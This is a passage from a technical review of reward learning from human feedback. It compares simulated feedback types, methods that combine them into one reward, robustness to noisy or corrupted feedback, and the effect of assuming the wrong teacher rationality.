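*ATLAS* (2026) adds that the reference policy can go out of date. DPO keeps the trained policy close to its reference. In a simplified model of drifting preferences, a fixed reference can cause an error that keeps accumulating. Regularly updating the reference limits the error.

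### Changes of mind and inconsistent answers

Discounting assumes that the latest answer is the best guide to what someone wants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable people's answers are by asking which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

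On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions were less similar when the sessions were further apart, which suggests that momentary inconsistency doesn't explain all of the change. The models' prediction errors increased over time for the least stable participants.

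Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others changed unpredictably, perhaps because of tiredness or lapses in attention. In both cases, NS-DPO would give the most weight to the last session, although a tired person's last answers may be their worst. If answers to repeated comparisons differ no more between sessions than within one, the designer has little reason to discount the older answers.

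*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining by having a model infer the current reward from a few recent comparisons. It also uses the time people take to answer, and proves that this information makes it possible to identify preferences the model hasn't seen before.

No single discount rate suits every preference. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, raises the question of whether safety constraints should take priority over newer preferences. NS-DPO doesn't give them priority. An old comparison that trains a model to refuse a dangerous request loses weight as fast as one about tone, so its influence fades unless newer data include similar comparisons.

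## Six feedback types compared in ten environments

Researchers usually test one or two types of feedback at a time, and each team corrupts the feedback in its own way, so we can't tell from their results whether ratings, for example, tolerate errors better than comparisons do. Metz and colleagues instead simulated six feedback types on the same tasks, added noise on a common scale and trained separate agents on each type. Comparisons, the usual choice, had no general advantage. Descriptions tolerated noise best, but people would find them very hard to give.

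### What the simulated teacher provides

Ratings and comparisons evaluate behaviour, while demonstrations and corrections show the agent better behaviour. Descriptions and descriptive preferences evaluate kinds of states and actions instead of particular recordings.

| Type | What the teacher gives | How the script produces it | Loss for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Divides the range of returns into ten equal bins | Squared error |
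| Comparison | The better of two segments | Picks the higher return and skips near-ties | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | A segment of expert behaviour | Runs trained experts and keeps the best run | Cross-entropy, against random behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a given segment | Pairs the expert's run with the original | Cross-entropy |
| Description | A reward for one kind of state and action | Averages the true reward over a cluster of similar steps | Squared error |
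| Descriptive preference | The better of two such kinds | Compares the average rewards of two clusters | Cross-entropy |

The segments come from 20 saved stages in the training of four expert agents, so they range from clumsy to skilled. To make a demonstration or a correction, the script returns the simulator to the segment's starting state and runs each expert from there. It keeps the best run if that run beats the original. An expert that starts halfway through a fall may only recover, so some corrections improve on the original far more than others.

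Each description contains much more information than a comparison because it covers a whole cluster of similar steps. The 10,000 segments have 50 steps each, and these steps are grouped into 10,000 clusters, so a description gives the average true reward of about 50 steps. A comparison covers two 50-step segments but shows only which segment was better. With the same number of labels, a reward model fitted to descriptions therefore learns something close to the true reward.

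### One noise level for six types

The ten environments include six simulated robots from the Mujoco physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid) and the Sweep Into task from Meta-world. The other three are driving tasks from HighwayEnv, in which a car must merge, drive along a busy motorway or get through a roundabout. Each reward model learned from 10,000 segments or clusters and then stayed fixed while the policy trained. The main results use five datasets and five random seeds, but the noise experiments use three seeds.

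Adding noise to the underlying reward lets one setting, $\beta$, control the errors in several feedback types at once. The script replaces each true value with a random draw from a normal distribution centred on that value, with a standard deviation of $\beta$ times the range of values in the data. It cuts the distribution off at the ends of that range. To compare two segments, it adds this noise to both returns and picks the segment with the higher noisy return.

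The formula implies the following for the best and worst segments in a dataset:

| $\beta$ | Average rating of the best segment | Average rating of the worst segment | Comparisons of the two that come out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 22% |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 49% |

Metz and colleagues describe this noise as mainly affecting segments with similar rewards. That fits the lower settings, but at $\beta=0.5$ the formula reverses more than a fifth of the most obvious comparisons and a larger share of the rest. They estimate that the noise is much milder, about as strong as normal noise a quarter as wide, and they don't report the resulting error rates.

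At every level, the better segment still gets the higher average rating and is preferred in most comparisons. The scheme therefore leaves out the harder case of a teacher who consistently prefers flailing.

The comparison between feedback types is only partly fair. In demonstrations, the noise affects the recorded states and actions, so the label that prefers the expert to random behaviour is never wrong. A $\beta$ of 0.5 means something different for demonstrations than for ratings.

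Applying equal noise to every feedback type also treats people as equally unreliable at every kind of judgment. Researchers often prefer comparisons because they expect people to compare two clips more reliably than they can score one, and equal noise removes that advantage. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find realistic noise levels for each type.

### Results with clean and noisy feedback

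With clean feedback, at least one type produced agents that matched the experts in three environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best. Metz and colleagues plot the agents' returns without giving the numbers, but the appendix lists the experts' returns.

| Robot | Average return of the experts | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,186 | Combining all six types matched the best single type |
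| Walker2d | 4,353 | Combining them did not help |
| Swimmer | 330 | Demonstrations did best, and noise had large effects |
| Ant | 4,030 | Agents fell well short despite accurate reward models |
| Hopper | 3,294 | Noise had little effect |
| Humanoid | 5,818 | Agents came close to the experts despite inaccurate reward models |

Returns often fell little even when noise made the reward model far less accurate. Descriptions were the feedback type most robust to noise. Noise changed their results a lot only on Swimmer, where it improved them.

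The paper seems to contradict itself about HalfCheetah. Its main text says feedback on this robot is "more susceptible" to noise, except for descriptions, while its appendix lists HalfCheetah and Hopper as more robust than Swimmer. The main text doesn't say what the feedback is more susceptible than, and a word may be missing. If it means that noise harmed other feedback types more than it harmed descriptions, both statements can be true, because the appendix compares robots. The two passages agree that descriptions worked well on HalfCheetah despite noise, but they don't establish how well the other types worked.

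Moderate noise sometimes raised the return, particularly for corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it works like label smoothing, by making the reward model learn mainly from pairs with clear differences. Corrections would benefit most because the script keeps them however small the improvement, whereas it drops comparisons whose returns differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. When a correction is only slightly better than the original, a clean label overstates the difference, as the Oracle's labels did in B-Pref, and noise makes the reward model rate the two more equally. But with only three seeds and many combinations of robot, feedback type and noise level, some of the increases in return are probably due to chance.

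As Metz and colleagues reduced the number of labels, every feedback type got worse, but comparisons remained relatively effective while ratings and descriptions declined noticeably. The test may have been a little unfair to those two, because the script computed the rating bins and clusters from the full dataset before discarding labels. Even so, the most robust type at 10,000 labels may not be the best when only a few hundred are available.

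A theorem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) appears to favour comparisons more strongly. It proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, comparisons rule out more candidate rewards than demonstrations or corrections can. This is because a comparison can rank any two trajectories, while demonstrations and corrections, as the theorem defines them, only rank trajectories with the same starting state.

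This doesn't conflict with the experiment. An agent can't choose where it starts, so knowing that a good run from one starting point is better than a good run from another doesn't change what it should do from either. The extra information becomes useful when the reward has to work in a different environment, a case Metz and colleagues didn't test.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

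Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's predictions correlated with the true reward on separate recordings. On the Mujoco robots, the correlation was high for most feedback types but lower for demonstrations and corrections. Noise reduced it most for ratings and comparisons. The correlation was a poor predictor of the trained policy's return. Agents did poorly on Ant despite a high correlation, but they came close to the experts on Humanoid, especially with demonstrations, even though the correlation was lower there.

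The reward for staying upright probably explains much of this contrast. Humanoid's standard reward includes 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. An agent that only stays upright can therefore collect 5,000 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps, which is most of the experts' average return of 5,818.

This bonus barely affects the correlation, because adding the same number to every reward leaves a correlation unchanged. The correlation mostly measures how well the reward model predicts the rest of the reward, such as the parts for speed and effort. Demonstrations are well suited to teaching balance, since the reward model learns to score an expert above a robot that moves at random and soon falls over. In Ant, the bonus is only 1 point per step, about a quarter of the experts' return, so the agent also has to learn to run. Metz and colleagues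 did not test this explanation.

A low correlation can also be harmless because some changes to the reward, such as potential-based bonuses, don't affect which policy is best. A high correlation can be misleading if the reward model overrates a movement that isn't in the recordings. The reward models in this experiment stayed fixed, so no new feedback could correct such an error.

Language models show a similar gap. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models' accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained on them. A score that also took the reward models' written reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95. The contrast is partly due to the narrow range of accuracies, from 73% to 76%, because differences that small would predict little even if accuracy mattered a great deal.

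A reward model's accuracy predicts performance better when the policy doesn't change. *RewardBench 2* found that its scores strongly predicted performance when a reward model only picked the best of several answers from a fixed language model. In reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models.

Razin and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why the policy matters. Let $V$ be the variance of the reward model's scores over the answers that the policy initially gives, averaged over prompts. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount then grows at least as fast as

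$$V^{-1/3}$$

If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Since $V$ depends on the policy's answers, the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

Shang and colleagues found a related problem with partial credit. They trained a small language model to follow two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point per rule could leave it following only that rule. Rewarding only answers that followed both rules could teach it both, even though this reward gave less information about each answer.

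If a robustness test had measured only reward accuracy, the reward models for Ant would have passed and some of the useful ones for Humanoid would have failed.

### Combining the six reward models

If different types of feedback lead to different errors, averaging their reward models might cancel some of them. Metz and colleagues first put the six predictions on a common scale by subtracting each model's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. One version then takes the plain average. The other gives more weight to reward models that seem certain:

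$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}$$

Each reward model consists of four partly overlapping networks. For feedback type $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average of their four predictions and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model for one type predicts an average reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model for another predicts −1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The weights, $1/\sigma_i$, are 10 and 2.5, so the combined reward is 0.6, whereas a plain average would be zero.

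On HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type and clearly beat the average of the six, which is useful to a designer who doesn't know in advance which type will work best. On Walker2d, it at best matched the average and sometimes did worse.

One likely reason for the failure is that four networks trained on the same misleading labels can agree on a wrong prediction, and the formula then gives that prediction extra weight. Metz and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated.

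Using fewer types may work better. In preliminary runs on HalfCheetah, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type in those runs, and adding them to larger combinations lowered the return. But picking the right combination required knowing the true returns. The paper also gives no results for combinations under different levels of noise.

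### From scripts to people

None of the feedback in these experiments came from people, and Metz and colleagues call human feedback an exciting next step. Data on the less common feedback types are scarce. Metz and colleagues mention a 2024 project by Yuan and colleagues that defined five types but collected labelled datasets for only two.

Some of the simulated feedback would be nearly impossible for a person to give in the same form. To correct HalfCheetah as the script does, a person would have to take over in the middle of a stride and control six joint torques for 50 steps. To give a description, they would have to read 17 numbers for the robot's state and six for its action, then assign a reward. Those numbers are averages over a cluster, so they may not match any posture the robot took.

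Metz and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Zhang and colleagues in which people use visual displays to rank clusters of states. Such rankings resemble descriptive preferences more than descriptions. They would show which kind of state is better, but they would lack the numerical rewards that probably gave descriptions much of their advantage.

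## One reward learned from four feedback types, tested in altered environments

Metz and colleagues averaged separate reward models, which helped on one robot but not on another. In *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers later tried to learn a single reward from all the feedback at once. They treated the true reward as hidden and each comparison, demonstration, rating or stop as evidence about it. For each feedback type, their method needs a formula for the probability of a piece of feedback under any candidate reward. The method made the learned behaviour more robust in several tests, but bad demonstrations could still ruin it.

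### Feedback as a choice among options

The idea goes back to Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, who describe many kinds of feedback as choices that roughly follow the reward. Their description has three parts: the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options the person could have chosen, a rule $\psi$ that translates each option into robot behaviour, and a number $\beta$ for how reliably the person picks the better option. The chance of choosing option $c$ is

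$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

When the options are two clips, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stand still from then on rather than continue, so the robot can infer that its plan was worse than doing nothing. If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward, the probabilities can be multiplied, even across feedback types.

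Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a grid containing a rug. The reward has three unknown weights, for walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. That rules out every reward under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal's weight. A demonstration of the same path also rules out rewards under which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good, because the person could have shown a path that missed the goal or grazed the rug.

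The extra information depends on a guess about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks a flashy package because they had no way to judge the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a wrong guess about the options makes the robot update strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

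### Four formulas for one reward

Baur and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons, with the total rewards multiplied by $\beta$. They treat a demonstration as a series of choices among actions. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi)=\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi}\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

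For ratings, they place cut-offs $c_1<c_2<\dots$ along the scale of total reward, which training can adjust. A trajectory with total reward $R$ gets rating $k$ with probability

$$P(k)=F(c_k-R)-F(c_{k-1}-R)$$

where $F$ is the logistic curve. With three levels and cut-offs at −1 and 1, a trajectory worth 2 gets the top rating 73% of the time, the middle one 22% and the bottom one 5%. The cut-offs need not be evenly spaced, because people rarely use a scale evenly.

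A stop comes from a supervisor who grows more likely to intervene as mistakes add up. The size of a mistake is $\Delta_t$, the value of the best action at step $t$ minus the value of the action taken. If the supervisor hasn't stopped the agent yet, the chance of a stop at step $\tau$ is

$$h_\tau=1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t\le\tau}\rho^{\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the supervisor's strictness, and $\rho$ sets how much earlier mistakes count. The probability that the first stop comes at step $\tau$ is $h_\tau$ times the probability of no earlier stop. With $\lambda=1$ and the paper's $\rho=0.1$, a single mistake of size 1 has a 63% chance of causing an immediate stop and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance of causing one at the next step. A stop is therefore mostly evidence against the last action, while a clip without a stop is evidence that none of its actions was very bad.

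### Training without weights between types

One neural network takes a state and an action and gives a mean and a variance for the reward. Another network estimates $Q$, since finding the exact optimal values would mean solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. Training maximises

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_m(y\mid R,Q)\big]-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+\lambda_{\text{TD}}\,L_{\text{TD}}$$

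The first term is high when rewards drawn from the first network make the observed feedback $y$ of each type $m$ probable. The second keeps the network's reward distribution $q$ close to a default $p$ with mean 0 and variance 1, so the reward stays uncertain where the feedback gives little information about it. The third makes the two networks agree by requiring the reward for a step to be close to $Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')$, the value before the step minus the discounted value after it.

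A designer who adds up separate losses has to decide how much weight to give one demonstration relative to 25 comparisons. Baur and colleagues avoid this decision because every term is the log-probability of some feedback under the same reward, so all the terms are in the same units. Adding a new type of feedback only requires a formula for its probability under that reward.

The weighting still depends heavily on a choice, the assumed $\beta$. When a reward function clearly favors an option the teacher rejected, the log-probability of the teacher's choice falls by roughly $\beta$ times the difference in reward, so doubling $\beta$ doubles the penalty. The published objective also averages the feedback within each type instead of summing it. Read literally, this gives one demonstration as much total weight as 64 comparisons, which exact Bayesian inference would not do.

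### What each type reveals on a grid

Baur and colleagues mapped the learned rewards on 10-by-10 grids, using 2 demonstrations, 256 comparisons or 128 ratings.

| Feedback | What it pins down | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Rewards along the expert's path | Most of the grid away from that path |
| Comparisons | A broad picture of the grid | Whether a busy intermediate cell is really as good as it looks |
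| Ratings | Where the goal is | The cells around it |
| Stops | Which areas are dangerous or poor | What to do beyond avoiding them |

With the feedback combined, the learned map closely resembled the true one.

The main experiments used three grids (one with a cliff, one with sparse rewards and one with traps) and three control tasks (CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot). In Acrobot, the agent swings up a pendulum made of two links. On each grid, scripts supplied 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 1 demonstration and 256 stops. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. The last column gives the result of averaging separately trained reward models.

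| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 54.9 |
| Sparse grid | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 | — |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | — |
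| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 105.6 | 93.5 | 59.9 |

No single feedback type was best in every environment. Combining all four was best or tied for best on the three grids and CartPole. On LunarLander, 32 demonstrations alone did much better than the combination, and adding any other feedback type lowered the score.

Learning one reward from all four feedback types beat averaging separately trained reward models by wide margins, except on the sparse grid. Baur and colleagues explain that the separate models differ in scale and in the extra bonuses they learn for intermediate states, so an average mixes quantities that aren't comparable. On the grids, their method also matched or beat a standard Bayesian inference method in about a thirtieth of the time.

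These conditions were favourable, because the scripts produced feedback with essentially the same formulas that the method assumes.

### The same total amount of feedback

The combined model may have done better only because it had more feedback. On a grid, it learned from 385 items and the comparison model from 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test with the total fixed at 64 items per task, or 256 for LunarLander, and searched for the best way to divide them among the feedback types.

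| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

On the sparse and trap grids, one well-chosen feedback type clearly beat all four together, and on the cliff grid the two approaches did equally well. Pairs did better, which suggests that feedback types complement each other but that 64 items are too few to divide among four types. The Acrobot and CartPole results are little help in comparing the options, since every combination scored above 97.

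Small differences between these scores mean little. On the cliff grid, the model trained on ratings had 64 of them in both experiments, yet it scored 41.1 in one and 61.6 in the other. The search also chose the split and the training settings using the true return, which a designer wouldn't have. A perfect search could have given nearly all the items to the best type, so part of the four-type model's shortfall is probably because the search didn't find good settings.

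### When the environment changes

A reward can produce good behaviour in one environment and still be wrong in ways that show up only in another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit the feedback equally well, even with infinite data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows formally that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave this ambiguity, and that feedback from an environment with different dynamics can resolve some of it.

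An agent that always moves as intended can follow a path beside a cliff perfectly without learning that the cliff is bad. But if its moves slip 20% of the time, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of the four other actions, each step beside the cliff carries a 5% risk of going over. Over eight steps, the risk is 34%. To see that a detour is worthwhile, the agent needs a reward that marks the cliff as bad. It could learn this from stops, but a demonstration of the path would teach it little about the cliff.

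Baur and colleagues tested this by learning each reward once in the normal environment, freezing it and training new policies on it in altered ones. They changed the environments in three ways:

- On the cliff and trap grids, they raised the chance of a random action in stages to 80%, at which point all five actions are equally likely and every method scores zero.
- In Acrobot, they made the two links increasingly unequal in length.
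- In LunarLander, they raised gravity by up to a fifth and added wind.

On the grids, rewards learned from all four feedback types together held up better than those learned from single types as slips became more frequent. The combination was also more stable in Acrobot. In LunarLander, its performance declined more slowly than that of a policy that imitated the demonstrations. However, the reward learned from demonstrations alone did at least as well as the combination, as it had in the normal game. The comparison with imitation is somewhat uneven because the imitating policy stayed fixed while the others trained again under the new conditions, though being able to retrain is one of the main reasons for learning a reward.

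It is less clear how much of the robustness came from mixing types and how much from having more feedback. The paper's appendix says these tests used the models trained on equal amounts of feedback, but according to PyPI's *MAVRL* page, where the code is public, they used the models trained on fixed amounts per type, which gave the combination far more feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* suggests a different way to get robust rewards, by collecting the feedback in several environments. Its algorithm first picks environments that resolve different ambiguities, then picks informative questions within each. With the same amount of feedback, it led to much lower regret in new environments than spreading the questions evenly.

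### When one type of feedback is corrupted

Baur and colleagues also made the feedback much noisier than the model allowed for. For comparisons, the true $\beta$ was 0.01 and the assumed one 5. At 0.01, a clip that earns 1 more per step is preferred 50.2% of the time, so the labels were nearly random. For demonstrations, the true $\beta$ was 0.1 and the assumed one 10. If one action is better than the four others by 1, a demonstrator takes it only 22% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ but almost always at $\beta=10$. The ratings had added noise that the model did not include, and the simulated supervisor was much more lenient about stops than assumed.

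The table shows how much of its clean score each model kept.

| Corrupted type | Alone: cliff | Alone: sparse | Alone: trap | All four: cliff | All four: sparse | All four: trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 25% | 55% | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 72% | 51% | 59% | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 35% | 22% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 10% | 93% | 38% | 50% | 77% |
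| Every type | — | — | — | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The combined model kept at least 90% of its score when comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, but it lost at least half its score on two grids when demonstrations were corrupted. Corrupting the other feedback types as well didn't lower its score further on those two grids. On the trap grid, the high figures for stops alone and demonstrations alone don't show robustness, because both models scored only about 46 before corruption. Each figure averages ten runs. On the sparse grid, most of the scores and their margins of error fit runs that either succeed completely or fail, so 90% there probably means that one of the ten runs failed.

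Including corrupted demonstrations gave worse results than leaving demonstrations out. A model trained only on clean comparisons and ratings scored 91.9 on the cliff grid and 82.3 on the sparse grid. A model trained on corrupted demonstrations as well as clean comparisons, ratings and stops scored only 38.1 and 50.0.

One reason is that the formula treats the action chosen at each step of a demonstration as better than each of the four alternatives, so a ten-step demonstration implies 40 preferences, whereas a comparison implies one. The extra preferences are useful if the demonstration is good. When *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* allowed only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons, corrections or stops did. But if the demonstrator moves at random, all of these preferences are unreliable, and the model is fitted to a reward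 under which the random moves look sensible.

Random comparisons, by contrast, contradict one another, so 64 of them mostly cancel out. The clean scores in this test match those from the experiment with one demonstration per grid, and with only one, no others can cancel out a bad demonstration. Averaging in the training objective may make this worse by giving that demonstration so much weight. Baur and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. They also used only random noise, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a teacher who consistently rates flailing highly.

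### Misjudging how rational a teacher is

The corrupted comparisons and demonstrations were harmful because the model assumed too high a $\beta$. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that assuming too low a $\beta$ is usually safer.

Suppose there are two candidate rewards, one under which option X is better by 1 and one under which option Y is better by 1. Each answer from the teacher multiplies the odds of the reward it supports by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 22,000 if the agent assumes a $\beta$ of 10 and 1.1 if it assumes 0.1. An agent that assumes 10 becomes almost certain after a single answer, even if the true value is 0.1 and the teacher's answers are wrong 48% of the time. If the true value is 10 and the agent assumes 0.1, five correct answers leave it only 62% confident in the right reward, but it would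 still choose the right option.

In simulated grids with coloured tiles, Ghosal and colleagues compared a default $\beta$ of 1 with a value fitted to each type of feedback. They fitted $\beta$ by telling the teacher to follow a known reward and measuring how reliably the feedback matched that reward. The fitted value led to much better policies when teachers were unreliable. When the default was too low, it led to policies about as good as those from the true value, but the estimated rewards were less accurate.

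Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some teachers whose errors followed a pattern. It cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11 (0 is optimal and 1 is random behaviour) for a teacher who was short-sighted and fixated on the most intense rewards. It didn't help with teachers who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

The right $\beta$ also affects which feedback is worth collecting. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were most informative later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative from the start if the teacher is unreliable, even when $\beta$ is the same for both types. An unreliable demonstrator can choose from many trajectories that reveal little, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two that differ informatively.

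They checked this with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery. Fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting $\beta$ helped most when the agent could choose which type to request. Outside an experiment, however, it may be hard to get people to act on a reward they have only been told about.

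A well-fitted $\beta$ can't correct a wrong model of how people choose. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated teachers with various biases and found that wrongly assuming the standard choice formula did much more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, and the agent concludes that the two are worth about the same. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward if they occur in the worst possible places. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error grows only in proportion to how inaccurate the assumed model is.

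Liu and colleagues note that one $\beta$ per person may also be too coarse, because the same annotator can be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses different $\beta$ values for two sets of demonstrations of the same task. People give the first set without guidance and the second after the robot points out aspects they neglected. Baur and colleagues' method could do the same by treating the two sets as separate feedback types, so that careless demonstrations would count for less.
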